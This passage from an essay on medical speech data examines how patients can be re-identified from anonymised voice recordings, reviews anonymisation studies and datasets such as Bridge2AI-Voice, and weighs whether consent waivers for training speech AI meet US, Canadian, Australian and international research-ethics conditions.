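The false-match rate is the share of different-speaker pairs that score above the threshold, and the false-rejection rate is the share of same-speaker pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false-match rate and raises the false-rejection rate. The two rates are equal at one threshold, and their value there is the equal error rate. A recogniser with an equal error rate of 2% wrongly accepts 2% of different-speaker pairs and wrongly rejects 2% of same-speaker pairs. At 50%, it does no better than chance. A higher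 equal error rate is therefore better for a patient who wants to stay hidden.

Even with a low error rate, an attacker may fail to find one person in a large population. The expected number of false matches is the number of wrong candidates multiplied by the false-match rate. At a rate of 0.1%, comparing P-0417 with 1,000 other people gives about one false match. Comparing it with a million gives about 1,000, and the attacker still has to pick out Anna Reiter, if she is among the matches. Choosing the match with the highest score helps, but a stranger sometimes scores higher than the right person.

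By the same arithmetic, a patient is easier to identify when the attacker already knows something about her. If only 300 people could have made the recording, the expected number of false matches is 0.3, so a match is probably correct. Each label or spoken clue that the clinic leaves in narrows the group of possible speakers and makes it easier to identify her by voice.

### Two studies from 2024

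Before 2024, researchers had rarely tested this kind of attack on medical speech. The Mayo Clinic experiments in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* simulated someone who obtains a clinic's unlabeled recordings and tries to name as many speakers as possible. No dataset contained both medical and public recordings of the same patients, so the researchers used celebrity interviews for the main test. They compared 1,000 to 7,205 named speakers with 150 to 1,000 unnamed ones, and put only five people in both groups.

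With a strict threshold, the system found about two of the five on average, whatever the size of the groups. False matches rose with the number of comparisons, from 0.02 for every correct match at about 100,000 comparisons to 1.41 at six million. Nearly all of an attacker's matches would therefore be correct in the small search, but fewer than half in the large one. The researchers concluded that the practical risk appeared small.

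That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that few patients have a named recording online. When the researchers also put every unnamed speaker in the named group, they found less than one false match per hundred correct ones, even with six million comparisons. A company that records its customers' voices could be much closer to this second case than to the first. The researchers also warned that someone might build a searchable database of voices scraped from the web, as companies have already done with faces.

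The next experiment used speech tests from 941 Mayo patients. When the attacker had named recordings of sentences, there were 0.54 false matches per correct match for other sentences and 98.5 for a held vowel ("aaah"). When the named recordings were also held vowels, the figure for held vowels fell to 0.39. So sharing held vowels instead of sentences protects patients only as long as nobody else has named recordings of held vowels.

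The Mayo team left the voices unaltered. Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits*, tested the effect of disguising voices. They used recordings, made with consent, of 2,742 German speakers, 1,443 of whom had a speech or voice disorder. Their more effective method shifts the resonant frequencies that give a voice its character by a random amount. It raised the equal error rate for the whole group from about 4% to 33%.

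Disguising the voices only slightly reduced the ability of trained programs to tell patients from healthy speakers. The researchers measured how often a program would rate a randomly chosen patient as more likely to have a disorder than a randomly chosen healthy person. On average, this fell from 97% to 96%. Detection became slightly worse for dysarthria, in which patients have trouble controlling the muscles of speech, and slightly better for dysglossia, in which the tongue or another speech organ has changed, for instance after cancer.

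Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also converted the error rates into numbers of false matches. Someone looking for one speaker among the 2,742 would get about 110 before the disguise and 898 after it, which they considered enough protection. In the group of 78 people with dysphonia, a disorder of the vocal folds, the number rose only from about 2 to 30, and the researchers admit that a person could listen to all 30 recordings.

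Then they tried a better attacker, who knows the disguise method, applies it to other recordings, and trains a recogniser on the results. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Patients | Original voice | Disguised voice, ordinary attacker | Disguised voice, attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | 1.8% | 36.6% | 7.1% |
| Dysglossia | 1.8% | 34.3% | 8.7% |
| Dysphonia | 2.2% | 38.9% | 10.5% |
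| Cleft lip and palate | 7.0% | 32.2% | 12.0% |

Most of the protection disappears against the better attacker in the last column. For the 78 people with dysphonia, the researchers' calculation would give about 8 false matches instead of 30. They describe this test as preliminary, but they should probably have given it more weight in their conclusion, because such an attacker is plausible. Many anonymisation programs are public, and a team that follows the fifth premise of the argument and publishes its methods also tells an attacker how to train the recogniser. This doesn't justify secrecy, but the anonymisation has to work against someone who knows the method.

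### Stronger attackers and uneven risk

By 2026, researchers commonly assumed that an attacker knows the anonymisation method. *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies, including the German one, for measuring privacy with recognisers trained on original speech, which makes a disguise look more effective than it is. The criticism is fair for the German study's headline figures, though the German team had already found the same problem.

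Laboratory tests can also err in the other direction, by attributing to the voice what the words revealed. Many use LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) reports that a speaker recogniser reached an equal error rate of about 30% using only the sequence of speech sounds, without the voice or the rhythm. The readers had distinctive books, so the text helped identify them.

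A more basic problem is that an equal error rate is an average over everyone in the dataset. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,949 speakers individually, using recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech. The researchers tested 18 set-ups, combining two anonymisation programs, three recognisers trained on the anonymised speech, and an attacker with one, three or five clips of each person. In each set-up, they tried 55 times to pick out each speaker from groups of 21 to 22,024 candidates, and counted how often the right person scored highest.

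The attacker almost never identified most of the speakers from one clip, but it identified most of them every time from five. The clips average about five seconds, so five contain roughly 25 seconds of speech, far less than a patient says in a consultation. The test does favour the attacker in one respect, because the right person was always among the candidates.

The risk also varied widely between speakers. In many set-ups, the attacker nearly always found one large group of speakers and never found another, so the average described hardly anyone. The people most at risk also changed from one set-up to the next. Dufour and colleagues called speakers "easy-to-link" if they fell in the most exposed quarter for a given set-up. Only five people were easy to link in all 18 set-ups, but 4,300 were in at least one.

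A clinic therefore cannot rely on testing its recordings once, removing the few patients with unusual voices and releasing the rest. A different recogniser, or the same one with a longer recording, may identify people the first test did not. The speakers were volunteers reading English, and patients may behave differently, but it is hard to see why that would make the risk more predictable.

### Hiding the patient without hiding the illness

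Franzreb and colleagues compared two ways of disguising the voices of people with Parkinson's disease, using recordings from Colombia and Spain. One transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read the transcript. The other, voice conversion, replaced each short piece of the recording with a blend of similar pieces from a healthy speaker.

The synthetic voice hid patients' identities better than voice conversion did. When patients repeated set sentences, the equal error rate was 38% in the Colombian recordings and 59% in the Spanish ones, compared with 21% and 25% for voice conversion. But the synthetic voice also removed most signs of the disease. A program for detecting Parkinson's had F1 scores of 79 and 86 out of 100 on the original sentences, but only 53 and 64 with the synthetic voice. With voice conversion, the scores were 76 and 82 if the researchers retrained the program on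 converted speech, and 54 and 70 if they didn't.

Voice conversion keeps the length of pauses and the general rise and fall of the pitch, which was enough for detection. It smooths out small irregularities because the healthy speaker doesn't have them. Anna Reiter's converted recording would therefore keep her hesitations but probably lose the shake in her voice. Conversion would also protect her less the longer she talked. When patients spoke freely for about half a minute, the equal error rate for voice conversion fell to 10% and 17%. Franzreb and colleagues expect an attacker who trained on impaired speech to do better still.

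The best way to disguise a voice depends on the illness, so CASA has five methods to choose from, ranging from pitch shifting to full resynthesis. It picks one, measures the result and tries again, up to seven times, and keeps notes that help with later datasets. Its developers tested it in five languages on 14 clinical tasks, including detecting depression, Alzheimer's disease and laryngitis. To pass, a method had to reach an equal error rate of at least 20%, lose less than three percentage points of diagnostic accuracy and reliably find any private details people mentioned.

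CASA passed all 14 tasks. The best single method passed eight, and an existing system that alters both voice and words passed four. CASA has a slight advantage in this comparison because it can keep trying until it reaches the targets, but a hospital would want it to do that. The results support the main idea that no single method suits every illness. Resynthesis reduced the detection of voice disorders almost to chance, while tasks that depend on what people say or where they pause still worked after several kinds of alteration.

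The weak point is the pass mark, an equal error rate of 20%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 candidates gets about 200 false matches, which is a lot to check, but an attacker with 30 candidates gets about six. In either case, the attacker has an 80% chance of including the right person. CASA did better, averaging 34% against a recogniser trained on anonymised speech, but an average has the drawback that Dufour and colleagues describe.

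Clinicians who listened to CASA's output mostly found it suitable for sharing with outside researchers under a data-use agreement. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated recordings from a study of suicide risk 4.78 for preserving the meaning and 3.56 for preserving the relevant qualities of the voice. They did not judge whether a hospital could post the recordings publicly. CASA's developers recommend human review where any remaining leak would be unacceptable.

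### What a trained model retains

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by never releasing the audio. It could train the model itself, or join a scheme in which several hospitals train one model and share only the model updates. ICT&health's *Privacy rethink needed for AI using speech in healthcare* (2026), a news report on a proposed "privacy stack", describes this as one of several layers of protection. Others include making varied copies of each voice and limiting what anyone can infer from the finished model.

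The last of these matters because a model can retain traces of the people in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone examines how a model responds to a recording to work out whether the developer trained on it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) cites earlier research in which such attacks worked on modern speech recognisers. It also cites work that found traces of the training data in HuBERT, a widely used model that turns audio into numbers for other programs to process.

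This is a narrower danger than a model that repeats a patient's words, because the attacker must already have a recording of the person and learns only that the developer probably used their speech. But if all the training data came from a clinic for depression, that would suggest a diagnosis.

Withdrawing is also harder once a company has trained a model, because deleting Anna Reiter's file does not remove its effect on that model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* proposes a remedy called speaker-level unlearning. The method finds where one speaker's recordings cluster in the model's internal representation, then retrains the model to scatter them while keeping its transcriptions accurate. This might help a patient who objects later, but only if the developer kept track of whose recordings it used, which is impossible if nobody can link the data to a person.

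### Bridge2AI-Voice

*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 48,226 voice recordings from 1,370 adults at five sites in the United States and Canada. The US National Institutes of Health funded the dataset so that researchers could study voice as a sign of disease. The participants consented to share their data, but the team does not treat their voices as anonymous.

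Researchers can get data derived from the recordings through PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, if they are credentialed users and sign a data use agreement. They receive spectrograms, automatic transcripts, and measurements of pitch, loudness and the estimated movements of the tongue and lips. The team removed the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list, replaced dates with intervals and clinic names with codes, and merged some answers that very few people had given.

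It also withholds voiceprints and drops every second time step from the spectrograms to make speakers harder to recognise. In some tasks people spoke freely and could have said anything, so for those it releases pitch, loudness and similar measurements, but no spectrograms or transcripts for now.

To get the audio itself, researchers must apply separately to an access committee and obtain their institution's approval, according to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026).

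Bensoussan and colleagues call the derived data low risk, which seems about right, but a spectrogram still contains much of the voice. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues converted ordinary recordings to spectrograms and back into sound without disguising them, and a recogniser had equal error rates of only 7% to 23% on the results. Bridge2AI's spectrograms are coarser and would probably give a poorer copy, but the protection comes from the agreement as well as the processing.

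Access to older collections is less restricted. Puerta-Acevedo, Alcalá-Durand and colleagues (2026) report in *HUPA* that anyone can download the Saarbrücken Voice Database, which has recordings of 2,043 people, 1,356 of them patients with voice disorders. The speakers hold vowels and say "Good morning, how are you?" in German. The recordings date from 2004 or earlier, when nobody could have tested them against today's recognisers, and nobody can now recall the copies already downloaded. Puerta-Acevedo and colleagues are more cautious with their own collection of Spanish vowels, which they release only to people who accept terms of use.

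### What "impossible to trace" can mean

Le-Duc and colleagues claim that recordings are impossible to trace while they still contain a person's speech. No experiment could establish this, because researchers can only test the attackers they have thought of. A team could defend a more modest claim, such as that a recogniser trained on its anonymised speech, given a minute of speech and 20,000 candidates, identified any given speaker at most a stated percentage of the time. The team would have to repeat the test as recognisers improved, and report results for the patients who were easiest to identify as well as the average.

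Some forms of speech data come close to being untraceable. A transcript that a language model has thoroughly rewritten and a synthetic voice reads aloud may contain very little that could identify the patient. Average pitch and loudness alone would also be hard to link to anyone. But developers of transcription software need real voices, particularly those that are hard to transcribe. Franzreb and colleagues found that a leading recogniser made about 31 errors per 100 words on the original Colombian sentences when the speakers had Parkinson's, compared with 10 when they were healthy. Training on smooth synthetic voices is unlikely to close that gap.

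It is wrong to call a recording of an ordinary consultation "impossible to trace" when the clinic has only cut out the names. A stranger with no other information would probably struggle to find Anna Reiter among a million candidates, but a company with a named recording of her might not. None of the error rates above measure whether someone who knows her would recognise her. For such recordings, the first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that some people would find it difficult to trace the speaker. Whether that is good enough depends on who receives the file.

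## When asking for consent is impracticable

If a recording can still identify the patient, researchers generally need a waiver from an ethics committee to use it without consent. The argument's third premise, that consent is impracticable, is about this situation. Ethics committees define "impracticable" more strictly than Le-Duc and colleagues do, and they also require other conditions to be met.

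### The American conditions

The Common Rule governs research on people that US federal agencies conduct or pay for. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a review board may waive consent only if it finds and documents that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
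2. researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver;
3. if they want to use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with information in any other form;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
5. researchers will tell people more about the study afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A board cannot waive consent for anyone who was offered broad consent and refused it. This protects people who refuse, but it also gives hospitals a reason not to offer broad consent, because a hospital that never offers it can apply for a waiver covering all its patients.

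Federal agencies added the condition about identifiable information in 2017. Under it, a speech team has to explain why edited transcripts or synthetic voices would not be enough. Developers of transcription software have a good answer, because they need real examples of impaired speech. That need is a reason to keep the patient's voice, but not her name or village. CIHR (2005), Canada's federal funder of health research, similarly advised researchers to consider first whether they need identifiable data.

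The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices, adopted the same five conditions in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (FDA, 2023). They apply to the clinical investigations it oversees, which could include a trial of software that detects disease from a voice. The FDA says researchers should include only people who consent if they can do sound research that way.

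Under HIPAA's own waiver, a review board or privacy board can let a clinic use or release health information without the patient's written authorisation. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the text, includes two conditions much like those in the Common Rule: the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and it could not practicably be done without the protected information. The board must also find that the risk to privacy is minimal. This requires an adequate plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible unless there is a health, research or legal reason to keep them, and a written assurance that the team will not reuse the information or pass it on, with a few exceptions.

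These requirements suit a study that ends. A team can destroy a list of names, but if the voice identifies the patient, destroying the identifier means deleting or disguising the audio. Publishing a dataset is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to pass the information on. A hospital might therefore get a waiver to train a model on its own servers but have no right to publish the recordings online.

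### When American researchers need no waiver

Many American teams never apply for a waiver because their work falls outside the Common Rule. When a company trains a product with its own money, the work may not be federally supported, and it may not meet the rule's definition of research, which is a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge.

Even in federally funded research, the rule protects only "human subjects", which for stored recordings means living people whose identity the investigator knows or can readily ascertain. If a laboratory receives P-0417 without the key and cannot readily work out that the speaker is Anna Reiter, it is not doing research on a human subject, so it needs neither her consent nor a waiver.

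Whether a voice recording "readily" identifies the speaker is open to argument, since it again depends on which named recordings the investigator has. Under the Common Rule, federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. They must also consider listing technologies that turn other data into identifiable information, and speaker recognition would be a reasonable candidate.

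Other studies involve identifiable information but are exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers information that is publicly available. Another covers researchers who see identifiable records but write down nothing that would readily reveal who the patients are, and who neither contact nor re-identify them. A researcher who notes a blood pressure from a chart can easily meet these conditions, but they are harder to meet with audio, because copying a recording also copies the patient's voice. A third exemption covers certain uses that HIPAA already regulates, but the researchers still need either the patient's authorisation or another permission under HIPAA.

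For stored recordings, the first and third premises are alternatives. If the data are de-identified, American researchers don't need to show that consent is impracticable. If they apply for a waiver, they have to explain why they need data that identify people. A team that relies on impracticability has normally conceded that the speakers are identifiable, so the two premises don't support each other in the way Le-Duc and colleagues present them.

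Canadian researchers have less freedom to decide this for themselves. *TCPS 2 (2022)* (Panel on Research Ethics, 2022), the national research ethics policy, doesn't require consent for a study that uses only non-identifiable information, but an ethics board still has to review it. The researcher has to convince the board that the information is non-identifiable for all practical purposes. The panel says that an uncommon occupation and a small geographical area both raise the risk of re-identification, so a board would probably want to know if the data mentioned a baker from Lindach.

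### Canada, Australia and the international codes

Article 5.5A of the Canadian policy covers the use of identifiable information collected for another purpose. Researchers who do not have consent must satisfy the board that they need identifiable information, that using it is unlikely to harm the people concerned, and that they will protect it. They must follow any preferences those people are known to have expressed, and obtain any other permission they need. They must also show that seeking consent is impossible or impracticable.

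The Panel on Research Ethics defines "impracticable" as involving hardship that jeopardises the research, not mere inconvenience. IWK Health (2023), a hospital in Nova Scotia, quotes the definition in the province's health privacy law, which requires more difficulty than inconvenience but less than impossibility. Neither definition sets a threshold for the number of patients or the cost, so boards can reach different decisions about similar archives.

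American rules require the research to be impracticable without a waiver, while Canada's Article 5.5A requires seeking consent to be impracticable. The difference matters for large collections. Suppose a clinic has recordings of 5,000 patients but current addresses for only 2,000. A team needs 1,000 speakers and expects most of the patients it can reach to agree. Asking all 5,000 would be impracticable, but the team could still do the research with those who consent, so an American board should refuse the waiver. A Canadian board might grant it for the 3,000 patients nobody can find, although the panel's reference to jeopardising the research gives it a reason to hesitate. Health Sciences North, an Ontario hospital, lists the criteria of a separate Canadian rule on altering consent, which requires the research to be impracticable, as in the United States.

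Canada's federal private-sector privacy law also allows an organisation to use personal information for scholarly research without consent if the research cannot be done otherwise, the information stays confidential and consent is impracticable. The organisation must inform the Privacy Commissioner first but does not need the commissioner's approval. A speech company would still have to show that training its product counts as scholarly research, which seems doubtful if the company never publishes anything.

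Australia's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research*, the code that the country's ethics committees apply, allows a waiver of consent only for research that carries no more than low risk and whose benefits justify going without consent. Asking for consent may be impracticable because of, for example, the quantity, age or accessibility of the records. Two other conditions would matter a good deal to a speech company. There must be no known or likely reason to think that people would have refused if asked, and commercial use of the data must not deprive them of any financial benefit they would be entitled to.

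The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, revised its *Declaration of Helsinki* in 2024. The declaration allows research on stored data when consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, but only after an ethics committee has approved it. For collections meant for many uses over an indefinite period, it refers researchers to the association's *Declaration of Taipei*. The 2016 version of that declaration is much stricter. It allows consent to be waived only to protect the population from a serious and immediate threat, and only when anonymous data would not be enough. A shortage of training data for medical translation is very unlikely to meet that standard.

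The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) are closer to national practice. Under them, a committee may waive consent for the use of stored data if the research would not be feasible or practicable otherwise, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk. A hospital can therefore cite Helsinki and CIOMS in support of an archive that would serve a single defined study, but if it wants to keep the archive for any future model, it has to explain why the Taipei declaration does not apply.

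### What makes asking difficult

In 2008, an advisory committee on human research told HHS how it interpreted "practicably". The committee stressed that the research itself must be impracticable, not just obtaining consent. HHS's *SACHRP Recommendations* describes the committee's letters as advisory, so boards need not follow them, but the FDA reads its own rule in much the same way. The letter also helps by separating difficulties that researchers often treat as one.

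Some people cannot be found, perhaps because they have moved or died, and if there are enough of them, a study limited to the rest may be too small to produce meaningful results. Shah, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation*, give this as a reason for the waiver they plan to seek. They want to test language models on the charts of 50 injured workers treated at a hospital system near Toronto between 2018 and 2024, and to train two of the models on 25 of those charts. They state that the workers' consent to treatment was not consent to research. They will argue under Article 5.5A that many of the workers left the programme years ago and that contacting them again is impracticable.

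That is a weak ground for 50 people, because a research assistant could telephone them in a few days and find out how many had really become unreachable. It would be stronger for the later study that Shah and colleagues hope to do, with about 1,738 records. They had not applied to either of their ethics boards by August 2026, and they say the study will not go ahead if the waiver is refused.

Asking can also cost too much. The Canadian panel accepts that the money and staff needed to contact people may be an undue hardship, but the American committee says boards should not rely solely on convenience, cost or speed. It seems fair to compare the cost of asking with the rest of the budget. A developer that pays people to transcribe every consultation by hand will struggle to show that it cannot afford a letter to each patient, while a university team with a million short calls and a small grant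 has a better case.

Asking for consent can also cause consent bias. If the people who agree differ from those who refuse or never reply, the results may be wrong even when the team contacts everyone. This is a scientific reason for a waiver, but the team needs evidence that the difference exists and affects the question under study.

Finally, asking for consent can itself reveal people's identities. *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay* (Williams, Parker and colleagues, 2025) used de-identified records of 2,274 African American patients with heart failure and the 11,448 staff who cared for them. The ethics committee waived the consent process. The committee and the researchers believed seeking consent would have increased the risk to confidentiality, because the researchers would have needed names they otherwise never saw.

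This reason is persuasive only if the researchers themselves have to ask for consent. The hospital already knows who its patients are and could write to them without giving the researchers any names. The Canadian panel prefers this arrangement when researchers want to contact patients again after a waiver. A letter can still do harm, for example if a relative opens an envelope from a psychiatric clinic, but a hospital that sends appointment letters already runs that risk.

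A clinic can also make it impossible to ask patients for consent by destroying the list that links codes to names. Destroying the list is good for privacy, but it would be odd to let a clinic that could have asked first use this as a reason for not asking. A committee should at least find out when and why the clinic destroyed the list.

### The Canadian stroke registry

*Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known evidence that asking for consent can spoil a study. The registry was meant to record the care and outcomes of stroke patients at hospitals across Canada, and nurses sought written consent before enrolling anyone. In the first phase, 39.3% of 4,285 eligible patients enrolled, and in the second, 50.6% of 2,823 did.

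In hospital, 6.9% of enrolled patients died, compared with 21.7% of those who were not enrolled. If about half of all patients enrolled, the true death rate was around 14%, and a registry limited to patients who consented would have shown about half that rate. Tu and colleagues also estimated that the registry spent about half a million Canadian dollars on consent in its first two years.

Few of the missing patients had declined to join the registry. According to an article from Sunnybrook, a research hospital in Toronto, there were too many patients to approach, and some left or died before they could consent. Others did not understand the language. Tu concluded that consent from everybody was desirable but often not practical. Sunnybrook reported that researchers supported the findings and privacy advocates were less enthusiastic.

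The study is strong evidence about registries of acute illness but weaker evidence about recorded consultations, because the nurses had to obtain signatures during a short hospital stay from people who had just had a stroke. At the Mayo Clinic, where staff asked patients before ordinary appointments, about three-quarters agreed to video recording. Language is a problem in both settings. A hospital could reduce it with interpreters and translated forms, and a company that sells medical translation would have difficulty arguing that this is impracticable.

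The registry also had to know what happened to nearly every patient, because it was calculating a death rate. Training a speech recogniser doesn't require such complete data, but it does require enough examples of each kind of speech.

### How refusals distort a sample

Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 people, 20% of whom are ill, for permission to use their recordings. It gets permission from 80% of the well people but only 40% of the ill, some of whom may decline because they are tired or worried about who will listen.

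| Group | People asked | People who agree | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 80 | 11% |
| Well | 800 | 640 | 89% |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 100% |

Although 72% of people agreed, illness appears about half as common in the sample as it really is. If only 30% of each group had agreed, the sample would have had 300 people, but the correct share of them, 20%, would have been ill. The distortion therefore depends on how much the two groups' consent rates differ, and it cannot be worked out from the overall consent rate.

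Researchers can sometimes correct for this if they know how many people in each group agreed. Counting each ill person in the sample 2.5 times and each well person 1.25 times restores the original 200 and 800. But the correction works only if the ill people who agreed resemble those who refused. If everyone with severe slurring refused, giving more weight to people with mild slurring would not train a recogniser to transcribe severely slurred speech.

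Unlike the stroke registry, a developer can also make up for a low consent rate by asking more ill people. If 40% agree, the clinic can get 200 ill speakers by asking 500. This may take considerable extra work for a rare disease, but for a common one, a low consent rate among the ill will often be a reason to recruit for longer rather than to grant a waiver. The argument from bias is stronger when a team wants to measure how often a finished model fails in a whole population, because that requires a representative sample. That sample can be much smaller than the training data.

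Reviews of studies find that consent bias is common but hard to predict. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, combined 17 studies with 161,604 eligible patients, of whom 66.9% consented. Participants differed from non-participants, but the size and direction of the differences varied between studies. A team therefore can't assume that its sample would be biased in a particular way, or by enough to matter. It could check by running a pilot that asks a few hundred patients for consent and compares those who agree with those who don't.

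The way patients are asked makes a large difference to the consent rate. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data*. The average consent rate was 84% in studies that used only an opt-in, and 96.8% in the one study that used only an opt-out. In another study that used both, the rates were 21% for the opt-in and 95.6% for the opt-out. People who opted in were more likely to be male and to have more education and higher incomes. The review found less bias with an opt-out, though only two of its studies used one.

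Some of that 95.6% may never have read the letter. An opt-out is weaker permission than an opt-in but stronger than none, because it gives people who object a chance to say so. A hospital that can reach its patients by post can usually offer an opt-out even when collecting thousands of signatures would be too expensive, so a team would struggle to claim that a waiver without notice is the only alternative to signed forms.

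### Old tapes and new consultations

The third premise holds better for some kinds of recording than for others. Suppose a neurology clinic finds 5,000 tapes of consultations from the 1990s and wants to use them to train a recogniser for slurred speech. The tapes resemble the legacy data that Le-Duc and colleagues have in mind, and the case for a waiver is good because many patients will have moved or died, and old recordings of people with severe symptoms may be hard to replace.

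A careful board would still want some evidence. The clinic could try to trace 200 of the patients and report how many it found. It could also check what it told patients when they were taped, because a patient who was promised that only medical students would hear the tape has come close to expressing a preference. The clinic would also have to show that the risk is minimal, which is far easier if the tapes stay on a hospital server.

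A commenter on the FDA's proposed rule argued that researchers should have to obtain consent from every person they can practicably ask, even when the rest of the group is out of reach. The five conditions in the final rule include no such duty, and the FDA accepts that a study may still be impracticable when some people could consent but too few to carry it out as designed. The commenter's proposal seems better for the tapes. Asking the patients who are easy to find would take the clinic little effort, and if many of them objected, the board would have reason to doubt that the others would have agreed.

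If every speaker on a tape has died, asking for consent is clearly impracticable. American researchers may not need a waiver, because the Common Rule protects only living people. HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after death, but it lets a clinic release the information for research if the researcher confirms that the research is only about the dead and that the information is necessary for it. However, the clinic may not know which patients have died. A tape may also include someone who is still alive, such as a daughter who came to the appointment, and a conversation about a patient's Huntington's disease reveals that the patient's living children may have inherited it.

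American researchers can often use videos scraped from the internet without showing that asking for consent is impracticable. The Common Rule does not treat a doctor's public lecture as private information, and it exempts even private information once it is publicly available. Under the American rule, Le-Duc and colleagues would probably not have needed the waiver they mention for their videos. The exemption does not distinguish between a lecturer who posted her own talk and a patient whom somebody else filmed in an emergency room. Asking is sometimes practicable, since a team can ask the channel that posted a video to pass the request on.

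The third premise is weakest for next month's consultations. Anna Reiter has an appointment, so the clinic can phone her beforehand or Dr Brandt can ask her in person. Someone asked the FDA why researchers could not seek consent when patients consent to their care. The agency replied that a study qualifies for a waiver only if it would be impracticable without one. A team planning to record ordinary appointments would rarely meet that condition.

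Asking for consent is not always practicable. A caller reporting a stroke cannot stop to discuss speech recognition, and some patients are too confused to decide, although a legally authorised representative may be able to decide for them. For everyone else, the question is how the clinic should ask for consent at the point of recording.

Clinics also shouldn't be able to turn new recordings into legacy data by waiting. A clinic that records patients in 2027 without mentioning research could argue in 2037 that it has lost touch with them. The American and Canadian conditions concern what is practicable when the researchers apply, so they don't plainly prevent this. A board could prevent it by refusing to count difficulties the clinic could have foreseen when it made the recordings.

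### Whether difficulty gives permission

Impracticability explains why researchers do not have consent, but it does not show that they may go ahead without it. A woman who cannot reach her neighbour to ask to borrow his car still may not take it. Similarly, a patient who spoke to a doctor in confidence has an interest in who hears the recording, and that interest is just as strong if her address is out of date.

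Defenders of waivers can reply that committees are not supposed to grant one just because asking for consent is difficult. The American rule also requires them to find that the risk is minimal and that the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare, and CIOMS adds that the research must have important social value. On this view, those conditions justify the waiver, and impracticability explains why the committee does not insist on consent as well. The car is then a poor comparison, because the neighbour loses the use of it, while a patient may lose nothing when a program learns from her recording on a secure server. The FDA also argues that researchers can respect people without asking them, by protecting their rights and welfare and, where appropriate, telling them about the study afterwards.

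This is a good reply, but committees still have to judge what people would have wanted, which is difficult. The 2008 letter to HHS advised boards to consider whether the people concerned would object if they knew about the waiver. It gave the example of placentas, which have special significance in some cultures. Using them without consent could wrong people without physically harming them. Some patients may feel similarly about a recording in which they learn that they are dying.

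Boards also cannot assume that nearly everyone would agree. One comment to the FDA cited a review of participation and refusal rates, which concluded that many people would not want to be in a study that had waived their consent. In Kho and colleagues' review, a third of patients did not consent, which suggests the same, although some of them may not have answered.

The reply also helps only researchers who apply to a committee. The MultiMed-ST appendix does not report that anyone independent considered the risk to the speakers or whether they would have objected. Without findings on both points, the third premise shows at most that researchers have reason to apply for a waiver.

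It may be impracticable to find the people on a set of old tapes, but a committee can get evidence of what they would have thought from a clinic's current patients. The clinic can easily describe the project to a few hundred patients with the same illness and ask whether they would mind. For especially sensitive information, the Canadian policy lets boards require researchers to hold such discussions. The Panel on Research Ethics notes that these discussions are not meant to replace consent. But if half of the current patients said they would object to a company hearing their consultations, a board could hardly find that the people on the tapes would have been content.

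## Consent to be recorded and consent to training

Dr Brandt plans to use an ambient scribe when Anna Reiter returns to the clinic next month. Dr Brandt could ask her for three permissions: to record the visit, to let the software company process the recording to draft the note, and to let the company reuse the recording to train its models.

She can give any of these without the others. She might let Dr Brandt tape the visit so that Karl can listen to it at home, and no company would receive the tape. She might object to a microphone but not mind if Dr Brandt dictates a summary after she leaves and a company types it up. Or she might refuse to have any consultation recorded but donate the message she left on the clinic's answering machine to a company that trains speech recognisers.

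American law does not always require a patient's consent for each step of recording a visit, sending the recording to a scribe company and training AI on it. HIPAA lets a clinic send patient information to a contractor working on its behalf without asking the patient. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, expect that a scribe company would usually be such a contractor. They also doubt that the legal doctrine of informed consent applies, because it covers treatments and a scribe only writes things down. The duty to ask about recording comes mainly from wiretap and privacy laws. If the company de-identifies the recording before training on it, HIPAA may not require anyone to ask the patient about training.

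Abridge, the company whose scribe is at the centre of most of the lawsuits below, suggests that clinicians mention "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and ask if that is okay (quoted in Sisson, *Does AI belong in the exam room?*). A patient who says yes has agreed to the recording and its use for her note, but not to training, because nobody mentioned it.

### Asking someone who is in the room

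Consent to training is hard to call impracticable when the clinician is already asking the patient for consent to record. Dr Brandt could add, "The company would also like to use the recording to improve its software, and you can say no to that." Some hospitals already do more than this for the recording alone. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it obtains written consent once a year, and spoken consent at each visit from everyone in the room.

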